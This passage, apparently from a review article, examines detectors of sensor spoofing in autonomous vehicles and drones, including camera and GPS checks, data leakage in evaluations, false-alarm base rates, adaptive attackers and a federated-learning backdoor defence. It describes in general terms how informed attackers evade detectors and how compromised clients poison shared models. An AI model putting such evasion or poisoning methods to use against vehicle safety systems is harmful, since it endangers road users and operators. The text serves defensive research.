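Xu and colleagues tested PhyScout with the Apollo driving system in CARLA and report that it detected every attack. They simulated one attack for each of the first five goals except destabilisation, and also tested a changed label. They did not test false IMU data or altered lane markings separately, so the table includes these only on the argument that they would produce the same conflicts.

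In PhyScout's test of a gradual shift, the reported position moved sideways by 0.2 metres in each of ten frames, and the mismatch rose to 132, far above the threshold of 40. Even at ten frames a second, this would be a sideways speed of 2 metres per second. An attacker trying to avoid detection would move the position much more slowly, so the result does not show how PhyScout handles slow drift.

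The simulated attacks also bypassed the sensors by rewriting messages inside Apollo, for example changing the label "car" to "bird". Xu and colleagues argue that this makes the test harder, because the false data are more stable than a real attacker could manage. That is true for detectors that rely on flickering. But the camera image stayed clean, whereas a real projector or laser might change the keypoints that PhyScout depends on. The researchers acknowledge this difference.

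They ran each attack in five scenarios, with five normal and five attacked runs in each, then set the thresholds to values that caught every attack. A perfect detection rate in similar scenarios is therefore partly a result of how they chose the thresholds. A long series of normal drives would be a better test of false alarms, especially with an object detector that makes ordinary mistakes.

In the even narrower physical test, a small ground robot drove indoors at about 1 metre per second towards printed stop signs, some with patterns meant to hide them from the object detector. PhyScout detected all the attacks from three angles and raised no false alarms for normal signs. The result supports the rule for hidden objects, but the test included no false GPS, inertial or lidar signals. Printed patterns also do not count as sensor spoofing under the stricter definition by Xiao and colleagues.

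Xu, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, generalised the method to other robots and divided the checks into global and local ones. Global checks use keypoints from the whole image to look for false positions and false motion. Local checks use only the keypoints inside an object's box to look for hidden and mislabelled objects. Because a box contains few keypoints, local checks use every frame, while global checks use only frames in which the view has changed substantially.

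The tests included ten simulations for each attack and setting, with different starting positions and obstacles. Outside fog, the new detector caught 99.5 per cent of attacks in 64 to 82 milliseconds. PercepGuard caught 99 per cent of label changes in 435 milliseconds, and DetectorGuard, a defence against patches that hide objects, caught 74 per cent of those attacks in 119 milliseconds. In fog, all three methods had a success rate of zero. The new detector could not find reliable keypoints there, and the boxes from the object detector flickered. The new detector also raised false alarms on motorways, where the higher speed left it with fewer stable map points.

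The extension's tests covered less than its aim suggests. As before, the simulations rewrote Apollo's messages, and the physical tests used a ground robot with printed patterns. Drones would be a more demanding test of the general method because they tilt, vibrate and often fly over grass or water, where stable keypoints may be scarce.

### Is geometry better than a neural network?

Xu and colleagues argue that existing defences, many of which use neural networks, cover few attacks, respond slowly, need expensive graphics processors and cannot explain their alarms.

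The first objection is largely fair, since PercepGuard cannot detect hidden objects and most lidar detectors check only for ghost objects. But HUDSON, the language-model system, handled added, removed, moved and mislabelled objects, and AVMON caught attacks on a drone's GPS and inertial sensors. PhyScout also depends on a neural network, because its local checks need boxes and labels from the object detector. The checks don't use a second network, but the object detector's mistakes carry over to them.

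The objection about delay applies more to large models than to neural networks in general. PhyScout took 55 to 75 milliseconds, depending on the attack, and spent at least 90 per cent of that time finding keypoints. Apollo needed 208 milliseconds to turn false data into a driving command, so an alarm from PhyScout could arrive in time to stop the command. HUDSON would be far too slow for that, but the small lidar network developed by Xiao, Pan and colleagues added only 9 milliseconds per scan. PercepGuard's longer delay lets it catch a label that was wrong from the start, which PhyScout's rule would miss because it responds only when the label changes.

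PhyScout needs no graphics processor and used about 8 per cent of the available processor time while the car was moving. However, Xu and colleagues measured this on a powerful server, and a small robot's computer would have less processing power to spare. Some neural detectors also need little computing power. For example, Tufekci and Tunc's network runs on a Raspberry Pi.

The strongest argument for geometry is that engineers can inspect an alarm. PhyScout can display the predicted and observed points on the image, so they can check whether the whole view has shifted or only one object fails to match. They can't check this from a neural network's anomaly score. PhyScout should also detect any new attack that creates one of the conflicts it checks for, without training on examples, but it would miss an attack that made all the data agree with the view. Xu and colleagues also tested attacks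 meant to disturb the keypoints, which had little success.

The main weakness is that every check depends on one camera. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude darkness, heavy fog and large changes to the image from their tests. A front camera also cannot check a ghost car that the lidar reports behind the vehicle. Bright light or a blurred image could weaken the protection for GPS, IMU and lidar all at once, which would make the detector itself an attractive target.

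A second detector that needs no camera, such as AVMON's comparison of motion with commands, would reduce this risk, because an attacker would have to defeat both detectors to falsify the vehicle's motion unnoticed. Two independent detectors could each have a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent and still keep the total at 1 per cent, whereas four separate detectors would be limited to 0.25 per cent each.

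## Do the published accuracy figures hold outside the test data?

These limits on false alarms are useful only if a rate measured in a test also holds on the road. A score of 97 or 99 per cent describes one detector on one set of sensor-data windows, which usually comes from a few vehicles and contains far more attacks than everyday traffic does. How well the score predicts performance on other journeys depends largely on how the researchers divided their data and where they got the attacks.

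### Recognising the flight instead of the attack

Suppose a researcher cuts ten normal and ten spoofed flights into 10,000 windows and picks a fifth of them at random for the test. Nearly every test window then has neighbours from the same flight in the training set. Windows from one flight share many things unrelated to spoofing, such as the wind, the satellites overhead and the gyroscope's offset that day. The network can learn that a certain offset belongs to a spoofed flight and label the test windows correctly, although the offset doesn't help it detect spoofing on a new flight.

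Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, measured this effect with artificial data. The two classes had eight recordings each, and every recording was cut into 50 segments of 20 numbers. Only one of the 20 numbers differed between the classes, and it allowed at most 65 per cent accuracy on a new recording. The other 19 varied from recording to recording, regardless of class. A classifier made of decision trees scored 99.5 per cent when Shulman split the segments at random between training and test data, but only 51.5 per cent, about chance, when Shulman held out whole recordings.

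Adding recordings reduces the problem only slowly. With 32 recordings per class, the random split still gave a score of 97 per cent. Shulman shows that even a simple linear classifier can memorise the label of every recording when there are fewer recordings than numbers per segment. Spoofing data sets often contain a few dozen flights, while a window of 96 readings from 87 channels holds 8,352 numbers.

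Some studies, such as *ST-GAT* (2026) on computer network attacks, space their windows so that they do not overlap. This keeps the same readings from appearing in both the training and test sets, but neighbouring windows from one flight would still share its wind and sensor offsets. Reserving whole flights for the test is safer. According to a survey of 17 scientific fields by Kapoor and Narayanan, which *ST-GAT* cites, leakage can change which model appears to be the best.

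Holding out whole flights does not help if all the attacks differ from normal flights in some irrelevant way. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives an example from internet-connected devices. A classifier reached an F1 score of 99.3 per cent on recordings held out from training when its inputs included calendar timestamps, compared with 88 to 93 per cent with other sets of inputs, because it was using the time of day as a substitute for evidence of an attack.

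The AV-GPS car data, on which Sabir and colleagues trained their liquid network, may contain a similar shortcut. *GPS-IDS* (2024), which introduced the data, recorded most normal and spoofed driving in separate sessions, merged them, and then split the readings at random to train and test its own classifiers. The classifiers' 14 inputs included latitude and longitude, so a classifier could do well by learning which coordinates appeared only during attacks. Such inputs are easy to remove. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks*, for example, deleted duplicate rows and three columns that identified individual records.

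### What happens to the score under a stricter split

Studies that try both kinds of split on the same vehicle spoofing data are hard to find. The best evidence comes from related tasks.

| Task | Measure | Looser split | Stricter split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a drone model by its radio signals | F1 score | 74% | 46% |
| Detect a drone by its sound | Recall at 5% false alarms | 93.7% | 87.5% |
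| Find faults in drone flight logs | Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Detect attacks on connected devices | Recall | 93.5% | 80.6% |

The drop in the first row is the largest because the data include only four recordings of each of two drone models. Shulman found that almost all of the drop was due to segments of the same recording appearing in both the training and test sets under the looser split. In the second row, from *EchoHawk* (2026), the looser split kept each file together but allowed files from the same recording session into both sets. Leakage can also distort a result without improving its headline figure. In the last row, the random split raised false alarms as well, so the F1 score barely changed.

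The flight logs in the third row are the closest to spoofing data. On these logs, *AeroTSBoost* scored 0.75 when the early part of each flight was used for training and the last part for testing. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision of the alarms as the detector catches more faults. Leaving a gap between the training and test parts reduced the score to 0.61, and testing on whole unseen flights gave 0.64. Part of the drop to 0.61 may be because the gap removed about two thirds of the faulty test windows, and the score depends on how common faults are.

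The more familiar area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.95 to 0.93 on unseen flights, so reporting it alone would have hidden most of the loss. Faults in the global position, which most resemble GPS spoofing, were much harder to find than the average fault. Their precision-recall area was 0.34 with the looser split and 0.26 on unseen flights, with large differences between runs. *AeroTSBoost* uses decision trees. The neural detectors in the comparison, which had no labelled faults to learn from, scored only 0.18 to 0.22 on unseen flights.

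Models can still score well under a strict split. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) divided the largest AV-GPS set into 29 continuous segments and kept each segment entirely in training, validation or testing. Its network had an F1 score of 95.4 per cent, although the test set contained only three segments. The 2026 drone study with 22 held-out flights also reported a high score.

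### Where the attacks come from

The easiest way to simulate an attack is to change the numbers in a normal recording. Mohammadi and colleagues did this with Honda's driving data, and Aldeen and colleagues did it with recordings of their drives in Alabama. Researchers then know exactly when each attack begins and can make it as subtle as they like. But the simulated attack never makes the receiver lose its satellites or the vehicle steer in response to the false position. A detector trained on such data cannot learn either clue, and it may learn to recognize quirks of the editing instead.

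Some edits are obvious. For the simulated part of AV-GPS, the researchers added each car's average coordinates to its position. They then added random noise as large as the spread of its positions over the whole drive, so the false position jumped from reading to reading. In *GPS-IDS*, a small neural network averaged an F1 score of 97.1 per cent on the simulated sets and 94.4 per cent on the real ones.

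A simulator can let the vehicle respond to the attack. *Deep Learning-Based Defense Against GPS Spoofing Attacks in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2025) describes a detector trained and tested on data from a modified drone simulator. Researchers can crash hundreds of simulated drones at no cost, but the simulated sensors have only the noise and faults that a programmer included. Rewriting messages inside the driving software, as in the PhyScout tests, has a similar drawback because it doesn't disturb the sensors themselves.

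Tests with real radio or laser signals capture the sensor's own reaction, but safety rules and cost limit the variety of attacks. In the part of AV-GPS recorded with real signals, the researchers kept the false signal within about 3 metres of a small rover in an open field. During one attack, the rover's reported speed rose to 80 metres per second, but it normally drove at no more than 2.5, so a simple check on maximum speed would have caught the attack. Tufekci and Tunc also transmitted real signals, but used only one drone and one kind of false GPS signal.

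### The public data

Most public driving datasets, including KITTI, nuScenes and BDD100K, contain no attacks, so each team has to add its own. The table lists four datasets that are commonly used, or could be used, for detecting false positions or related faults.

| Data set | Size | Vehicle or receiver | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEXBAT | 10 recordings of 400 seconds | Stationary and moving GPS receivers | False time or position in 8 recordings |
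| AV-GPS, real | 69,568 readings | One-tenth-scale rover | False GPS while driving straight, turning or standing still |
| AV-GPS, simulated | 146,340 readings | Cars in one simulated town | Altered coordinates in half the readings |
| UAV-SEAD | 1,396 flights, over 52 hours | Various drones with PX4 | None, only natural faults |

TEXBAT, the Texas Spoofing Test Battery, has long been the standard test for GPS receivers. *GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* (2017) says its attacks came from the most advanced civil GPS spoofer publicly disclosed at the time. According to *Spotr* (2020), the first 100 seconds of each attack recording contain no spoofing. That leaves about 40 minutes of spoofing in total, which researchers often cut into many thousands of samples.

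*UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) collected real indoor and outdoor flights with no attacks or other artificial changes, which makes its data valuable for measuring false alarms. The 2017 receiver study gave false-alarm tests more weight than attacks. Of its 27 recordings, only 6 contained spoofing, while 14 had heavy signal reflections and 4 had jamming.

*Unsupervised Intrusion Detection System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle with Less Labeling Effort* (2020) used only three flight logs, one of them with GPS spoofing. There is no shared benchmark for deciding how much data is enough. Chen's survey of GPS spoofing detection for connected vehicles lists the lack of benchmarking standards as a key challenge, along with performance that varies between environments.

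### A new place, attack or receiver

In tests on AV-GPS, detectors' scores fell after a small change in surroundings, in one case sharply. The second real set comes from a park about four miles from the first location. It used the same rover, but the park had more trees. *GPS-IDS* reports that a support vector classifier had an F1 score of 99.7 per cent when trained and tested in the park. On the first set, it scored 10.9 per cent and caught only 6 per cent of the spoofed readings. A small neural network's score fell much less, from 99.2 to 92.4 per cent.

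The park data contain no attacks during turns, which probably explains part of the failure. In the reverse test, the support vector classifier was trained on the larger and more varied first set and scored 99.8 per cent on the park data. Variety in the training data seems to have mattered more than where the data were collected.

Sabir and colleagues found a different problem when they moved their network from the first set to the park without retraining. It missed almost no attacks, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.9 to 12.6 per cent. The area under the ROC curve was 0.9999, so some threshold would have separated genuine and false readings almost perfectly, but the one from the first location was too low. A developer can correct this kind of error relatively easily by choosing a new threshold from normal drives in the new place, without staging any attacks there.

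However, a network that does well at one new location may do badly at the next. The team's other liquid network, described earlier, had few false alarms in the park but many on the third set. The network that had done badly in the park had a false alarm rate of only 3.2 per cent on the third set. That set has only about 230 normal readings, so the two networks differ by roughly 20 false alarms, but the reversal is still a reason not to rely on a single test at a new location.

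Accuracy can fall more when a detector faces a new attack than when it faces a new location. In *Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection*, Marata, Sankari and colleagues (2025) review an autoencoder-based detector by Iqbal and colleagues that was over 99 per cent accurate on TEXBAT when the training and test recordings were similar, but 44 per cent accurate on one recording with an unfamiliar attack. In their own earlier tests across recordings, accuracy ranged from 52 to 99.9 per cent, and training on sophisticated attacks worked better than training on simple ones.

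Marata and colleagues propose training a network to adapt quickly from a few labelled samples of a new attack. They report more than 95 per cent accuracy across TEXBAT and a second collection, OAKBAT. But a vehicle under attack has no labelled samples of that attack. They also cut one minute of clean signal and one minute of spoofed signal into 15,000 pieces each, 4 milliseconds long. If the samples for adaptation and the test came from the same minute, the network may have learned to recognise the recording, as in Shulman's experiment.

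Receivers differ too. *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification* (2025), which deals with jamming, shows that data from controlled and real environments differ enough to require adaptation methods, and compares 24 of them. Even when a detector is trained and tested on the same data set, its accuracy can depend considerably on which data set is used. The detector in *Deep Learning Detection of GPS Spoofing* (2022) was 99.93 per cent accurate on drone flight messages and 83.23 per cent accurate on TEXBAT.

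### When attacks are rare

A detector that classifies ten windows of sensor data a second processes 36,000 an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produces 36 false alarms an hour. Limiting false alarms to one in every hundred 20-minute flights would require a rate of about one in 1.2 million windows. The real requirement is somewhat less strict because false alarms tend to come in clusters. Waiting for several suspicious windows in a row also helps, but less than multiplying their individual false alarm rates would suggest, because neighbouring windows share readings and tend to be misclassified together.

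Counting whole flights instead of windows makes the figures look better, but alarms can still be wrong most of the time. If p is the share of flights under attack, r is the recall and f is the false alarm rate per flight, then the share of alarms that are right is

precision = r p / [r p + f (1 − p)]

Suppose attackers spoof one flight in 10,000, and a detector has a recall of 97.5 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per flight. In 10,000 flights, it would raise about one correct alarm and 100 false ones, so its precision would be about 1 per cent. In a test where half the flights are spoofed, the same detector would have a precision of 99 per cent and an F1 score of 98 per cent, compared with an F1 score of about 2 per cent in ordinary traffic.

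The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common spoofing is in the area. Where attackers spoof one flight in ten, about 92 per cent of alarms would be correct. A drone operator near a known source of false signals could therefore use a detector that would be a nuisance elsewhere.

If one flight in 10,000 is attacked, half the alarms will be right only if the detector raises a false alarm on no more than about one normal flight in 10,000. Existing tests are far too small to confirm this. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent flights, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n. Even with no false alarms, the 42 normal flights in the 2026 drone study could show only that the rate is below about 7 per cent. Confirming a rate of one in 10,000 would take some 30,000 flights without a false alarm. A manufacturer could collect this data by running the detector silently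 on ordinary flights, since no attacks are needed.

### Computing on board, and what to do after an alarm

A laboratory detector may use information or hardware that a moving vehicle lacks. *AeroTSBoost* fills gaps in a flight log using later readings, which a drone in the air does not yet have. Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems*, point out that small drones have little spare computing power, memory and energy, and that every extra watt shortens the flight. They suggest leaving simple consistency checks on the drone and sending heavier work to nearby computers or a ground station. The defence then depends on a radio link that has limited bandwidth and that an attacker can jam.

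Detection delay remains a problem even for small models. On the continuous AV-GPS drive, the neural network in *GPS-IDS* detected the attack after 10 seconds, while the rover's own Kalman filter took 23. The false signal needed 4 to 7 seconds to take over the receiver, and the rover logged only one reading a second. In 10 seconds, the rover travels about 10 metres at its usual speed, while a car at 15 metres per second would travel 150.

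An early alarm is useful only if the vehicle can respond safely. A drone's usual failsafes include flying home, hovering and landing. Flying home relies on GPS, and hovering often does too, so a drone trying to stay in place may move as the false position moves. Landing doesn't require GPS, but the drone may be above a road or a lake. A car can stop, but braking suddenly for a false alarm is dangerous.

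A milder response is to give GPS less weight by raising R, the variance that the Kalman filter assumes for GPS measurements. The estimate then relies more on the other sensors, and a brief false alarm reduces accuracy only slightly. The vehicle can navigate this way for as long as its other sensors remain accurate enough, which is much longer for a car with wheel sensors, lidar and a map than for a small drone with only an IMU. The acceptable rate of false alarms therefore depends on the response. A few dozen an hour may be tolerable if each one lowers the weight of GPS for a few seconds, but not if each one makes the drone land.

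### In production vehicles

There is no public evidence that any production car or drone uses a learned detector for sensor spoofing. Manufacturers may keep such a defence secret, but then nobody outside the company can check its accuracy. The documented protections in PX4 and ArduPilot are the gates and failsafes described at the beginning. The detectors that researchers have connected to Apollo ran in simulation or on small robots.

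*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that moving a defence out of the laboratory can create new errors. The study tested ways of cleaning manipulated images, not detectors, on OpenPilot, a production driver-assistance system that uses a neural network to estimate the distance to the car ahead. Under one attack, randomly resizing and padding the image reduced the average error from 18 to 5 metres when the car ahead was within 20 metres, but raised it from 5 to 22 metres when the car was 60 to 80 metres away.

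## How do the detectors fare against an attacker who knows them?

Detection rates are less dependable than false alarm rates, because an attacker who learns how the detector works can change the attack. Normal traffic does not react to the detector, so a false alarm rate measured on enough normal journeys should hold on similar ones. Most reported detection rates come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. A few teams have also tested their own detectors against an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and tries to avoid an alarm.

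### What the attacker may know

Researchers usually distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with no knowledge may not know that the vehicle has a detector. An attacker with query access can only feed inputs to the detector and observe whether it raises an alarm, for instance by experimenting on a vehicle of the same model. An attacker with full knowledge, or white-box access, knows the algorithm, the trained weights and the alarm threshold. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) also includes knowledge of the system's motion and its controller in this definition. Such an attacker can simulate the vehicle's normal behaviour and keep the false data within the range that the detector tolerates.

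An attacker can know the vehicle without knowing the detector. In the PercepGuard tests by Man and colleagues, even the "unaware" attacker knew every weight of the object detector and lacked only knowledge of PercepGuard. The attackers in the AD² study by Sahu and colleagues knew neither the driving system nor the detector and couldn't make queries. They could only apply ready-made distortions or prepare their attacks on a surrogate, a similar network of their own.

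A test against attackers who don't know the detector gives only an upper bound on its security. An informed attacker can always use the same attack as an uninformed one, and will choose another only if it works better. Suppose a detector catches 99 of 100 attacks. An attacker who can work out which one it misses will use that one every time, and the detection rate will fall to zero. Tests with informed attackers also give only an upper bound, because the researchers may have overlooked a better attack, but the bound is usually tighter.

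### Why networks are exposed

Small changes to an image, hardly visible to a person, can cause a neural network to make large errors, partly because the network has so many inputs. A colour image of 416 by 416 pixels, the size used in the PercepGuard tests, contains 519,168 values. A very simple network might multiply each value by a weight of 0.0001 or −0.0001 and add up the results. If every value changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out and the total typically shifts by about 0.0007. If every change raises the total, it shifts by 0.52, roughly 700 times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in much the same way.

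Detectors of false sensor data can have a similar weakness. In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) examined a detector for a hydraulic test rig with 17 data channels. It flagged 82.8 per cent of random errors in single channels. They then considered attackers who controlled one to four channels and wanted to influence one of four automated judgements about the rig's condition. In 64.7 per cent of these cases, a small change could affect the judgement and leave the detector's residual almost unchanged. The detector compressed the data into eight residual values, and a version that kept all 85 had no such blind spots.

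Two neural detectors in the same study had no complete blind spots either, but attacks tailored to a particular judgement exposed 24 to 39 vulnerable combinations of channels and judgements in each round of tests. The study used a rig rather than a vehicle, but the result gives reason to doubt any detector tested only with random errors.

An attacker outside the vehicle has less freedom than someone who edits its data, because the false signal has to pass through the real sensor. Man and colleagues list a display's size, position and brightness among the limits on a camera attack. Colours also change between the display and the camera. In simulation, informed attackers using small patches made the object detector mislabel 73 per cent of vehicles. On the road, they succeeded in 45.5 per cent of trials with a monitor and 20 per cent with a projector.

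PercepGuard caught all the informed attacks that worked on the road. The patches made the vehicle's bounding box less steady, although they were meant to give it the shape and movement of a pedestrian's. Man and colleagues recorded only 45 videos for all types of attack, so few can have shown a successful informed attack.

### Camera detectors under informed attack

PercepGuard compares an object's label with the movement of its bounding box. In the simulated test on dashcam videos, informed attackers computed patches to make a car look like a pedestrian to both the object detector and PercepGuard. The last column of the table shows the share of all cars for which they succeeded.

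| Patch size | Caught, unaware attacker | Caught, informed attacker | Informed attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 pixels | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| 40 × 40 pixels | 100% | 90.3% | 7.8% |
| 60 × 60 pixels | 100% | 85.7% | 12.6% |

Larger patches helped the informed attackers but not the unaware ones. A 60-by-60-pixel patch can cover the back of most cars in these videos, and Man and colleagues estimate that it would require a display at least three times as wide as the one in their road tests.

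Man and colleagues trace the weakness to an ambiguity in the camera image. A car ahead driving at the same speed hardly moves in the image, and neither does a pedestrian standing in front of a waiting car, so the attacker only needs to change the shape of the box. Speed data can resolve the ambiguity, because a pedestrian cannot keep pace with a car at 30 miles per hour. When PercepGuard also received the car's own speed and the other object's relative speed, it caught 99.4 per cent of informed attacks with the largest patches. However, that test used simulated traffic, while the 85.7 per cent came from real videos, so part of the improvement may be due to the different data.

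The added protection also depends on genuine speed data. When the attacker could falsify the car's speed sensor as well as the camera image, detection fell to 85.3 per cent. Falsifying the lidar, which supplied the relative speed, instead of the speed sensor reduced detection only to 97.9 per cent, probably because the changing size of the box already shows whether an object is getting closer. When all three sensors were under attack, PercepGuard caught 72.7 per cent of attacks, fewer than it had caught without any speed data. Man and colleagues consider such an attack extremely difficult because it requires detailed knowledge of three systems and precise coordination.

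PercepGuard did worst when the attacker could alter more than half of the image. Without speed data, it caught only 42 per cent of these attacks. The paper gives the attacker's success rate, the share of cars mislabelled without an alarm, as 62.7 per cent, but its own formula yields 50.8 per cent. With speed data, again in simulated traffic, PercepGuard caught 96.9 per cent of the attacks.

The LSTM in PercepGuard is less sensitive than the object detector to small changes in its input. Man and colleagues directly altered the bounding boxes of 181 tracks to find the smallest change that would make the LSTM classify each track differently. In over 87 per cent of cases, the altered boxes overlapped the originals by no more than half. The LSTM receives four numbers per frame, compared with half a million for the object detector, so an attacker has far fewer small changes to combine.

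Xu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could disrupt PhyScout, which checks reported data against keypoints in the camera image. In one test, they shifted keypoints by 15 pixels each in a street scene recorded by a stationary car. PhyScout's calculations went wrong only after they had moved more than 62 per cent of the keypoints. The keypoints were scattered across the image, so an attacker would need many patches at once.

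In a second test, they computed patches to increase the mismatch between predicted and observed keypoints, and tried each of three sizes ten times at random positions. The patches had little effect. The average mismatch was 3.47 for the smallest patch and 3.40 for the medium one, while PhyScout's alarm thresholds range from 10 to 40. For the largest patch, the paper reports an average of 4.69 and a maximum of 4.51. At least one of these figures is wrong, since an average cannot exceed the maximum, but both are well below the thresholds.

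Both tests measured how easily someone could cause a false alarm, which matters because repeated false alarms might lead an operator to switch the detector off. Xu and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could hide a false position or a ghost obstacle, which would require keeping the mismatch low while the reported data were false. PhyScout's 100 per cent detection rate therefore applies only to attacks that made no attempt to avoid detection.

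AD² also had a perfect score, but Sahu and colleagues say they assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks have defeated similar detectors but doubt that such attacks are feasible in a real-time system. They argue that an attacker would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals to evade AD², and that background noise would disturb those signals. This is plausible for the blurred images and coloured strips in their test, but less convincing for the ghost objects. They added those by editing pixels, and an attacker who could do that would not have to contend with background noise.

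### Measuring what an attacker can still do

A detection rate depends on which attacks the researchers tried. Researchers can also measure a detector's security by the largest error an informed attacker could cause without triggering an alarm. Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017) did this in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* for a small ground robot with an indoor positioning system, wheel sensors and lidar. Their detector, which uses no neural network, predicts the robot's motion from its commands and compares the prediction with each sensor's readings. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector but could not falsify all three sensors at once.

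In 20 experiments, both the false alarm rate and the share of missed attacks averaged below 1 per cent. To avoid an alarm, an attacker had to keep the false shift in the robot's position below about 0.02 metres and any change in wheel speed below 0.006 metres per second. If nothing corrected it, such a change in wheel speed could add up to an error of 0.36 metres in a minute, but Guo and colleagues argue that the robot's controller keeps the error from accumulating. They also considered an attacker who switches between targets, but rejected this possibility because the detection delay is short, without testing it.

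These limits are small because the robot's sensors are accurate, so they do not apply to a car or drone that relies on GPS. In the earlier example of a car whose GPS residual had a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, a threshold with 1 per cent false alarms would let through errors of up to about 3.9 metres. That is almost 200 times the robot's limit, and large enough to put a car in the wrong lane. Few neural detectors come with a comparable figure, though it would be more useful to an operator than another detection rate above 99 per cent.

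Some defences are instead designed for specific attacks. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) deals with roadside mirrors that reflect a lidar's beams and create a phantom obstacle. The program finds points that appear to lie behind a flat, opaque surface and checks whether they are unusually dark, because light from a phantom point loses energy at the mirror twice. On recordings of real attacks, it removed 96.3 per cent of the phantom's points and left 99.99 per cent of other points untouched.

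MirrorGuard has no learned components, and its threat model includes an attacker who knows every parameter. Bouferroum and colleagues limit its scope to attacks that meet four conditions: the mirror is large enough to look flat, it is brighter than its surroundings, the phantom appears within a certain distance behind it, and the phantom remains visible over several scans. An informed attacker would look for an arrangement outside these limits, but the developers can look for the same arrangements.

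### Poisoned training

An attacker can also weaken a detector before it enters service by corrupting its training data. This is a particular risk in federated learning, where each vehicle trains a copy of a shared network on its own recordings and sends only the new weights to a coordinator that combines them. A compromised vehicle can add a backdoor to the shared network, which makes it accept false signals with a certain characteristic while it otherwise behaves much as before.

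*Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* simulates ten drones, two of them compromised, that together train a small GPS classifier. Without an attack, the classifier already accepted 64 per cent of false signals that had the characteristic chosen by the attacker. The attack raised this to 88 per cent. It rose to 94 per cent if the coordinator gave more weight to drones that reported high accuracy, because the compromised drones could exaggerate their accuracy.

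With ordinary averaging, the network's overall accuracy fell from 71.1 to 69.3 per cent, so a developer who watched only accuracy might not notice the backdoor. Recall was a better warning sign because it fell further, from 53 to 36 per cent.

The study's defence requires a coordinator with some trusted recordings. For each of eight signal features, the coordinator takes known false signals, gives that one feature a normal value and measures how many of them each submitted network still recognises. It then calculates a suspicion score:

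s = (m − d) / MAD

Here d is the network's recall, m is the median recall of all the networks, and MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the networks normally differ. A network loses influence if its highest score across the eight features is above 2. The coordinator then combines the weights by taking their median, which limits the effect of extreme values.

Suppose the median recall is 40 per cent, the MAD is 2 percentage points and a compromised network has a recall of 20 per cent. The compromised network's score is 10, so it loses nearly all its influence. If the honest drones have recorded data very different from one another's, the MAD might be 10 points. The same network would then have a score of 2 and keep its full influence.

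When all drones had similar data, the defence flagged both compromised drones in every round and wrongly flagged an honest one once in 288 cases. Acceptance of the chosen false signals fell to 61 per cent, slightly below the level without an attack. When the share of spoofed readings differed between drones, the defence flagged the compromised drones in either 8 per cent of cases or none, depending on how large the difference was. The median still limited the damage, but the attack raised acceptance by 6 to 10 percentage points.

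Multi-Krum, a simpler method that selects updates resembling one another, did nearly as well against two compromised drones. But the user has to set the number of attackers to expect. When it was set for two and there were four, the attack raised acceptance by 28 points, compared with about 1 point or less under the new defence.

The study also tested attackers who knew the defence and trained their networks to pass its checks. They recovered most of their normal influence but lost the backdoor, because a network cannot easily recognise false signals in the check and accept the same kind of signals in use. The researchers did not test attempts to distort the median or the MAD. The defence assumes that most drones are honest, and the study's data all came from a single receiver. At best, the defence restores the original detector, which missed 47 per cent of false signals.

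### Making detectors harder to evade

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training data so that the network learns to resist such attacks. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) applies this to a network that estimates which parts of the surroundings a lidar can see. A few false points distorted the estimates of conventional algorithms, while adversarial training made the network more resistant. According to the paper, simple filters for stray points are not enough against an attacker who adapts to them.

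Adversarial training helps only if genuine and false data differ in a way the network can learn, which is why it did little to stop the fake lidar cars in the tests by Sun and colleagues described earlier. It also prepares the network only for the kinds of attack its developers thought of, so they need to repeat the informed attack against the newly trained network.

Randomness can help even if the attacker knows the whole design, because the system makes its random choices only during operation. A 2015 method by Shoukry and colleagues inserts probes at random moments and checks how the sensor responds. Newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses or use the pulse fingerprinting described earlier. According to Bouferroum and colleagues, this makes it impractical to inject false points that must be synchronised with the sensor. But *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming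 Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites experiments in which these measures did not prevent serious failures, such as missing a pedestrian.

These findings are compatible because an attacker must control exactly when the false echoes arrive to place a convincing ghost car, but needs less precision to overwhelm the sensor with light. Random timing doesn't stop mirror attacks either, since the mirror returns the lidar's own pulses. PhyScout may benefit from accidental randomness, because its map points vary slightly between runs. Xu and colleagues suggest that a patch computed for one run would therefore work poorly in another.

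Hiding a detector's weights can weaken an attack, but developers cannot count on it. Chebolu and colleagues gave attackers only surrogates of the hydraulic rig's detector and of the models that judged its condition. With full knowledge, the attacks had a median effect of 0.155 on a standardised scale. With surrogates of the same design, the effect ranged from 0.058 to 0.156, depending partly on how much of the training data the attackers had. With a surrogate of a different design, the effect was 0.089, more than half the effect with full knowledge. Hiding the weights also prevents outsiders from testing the detector.

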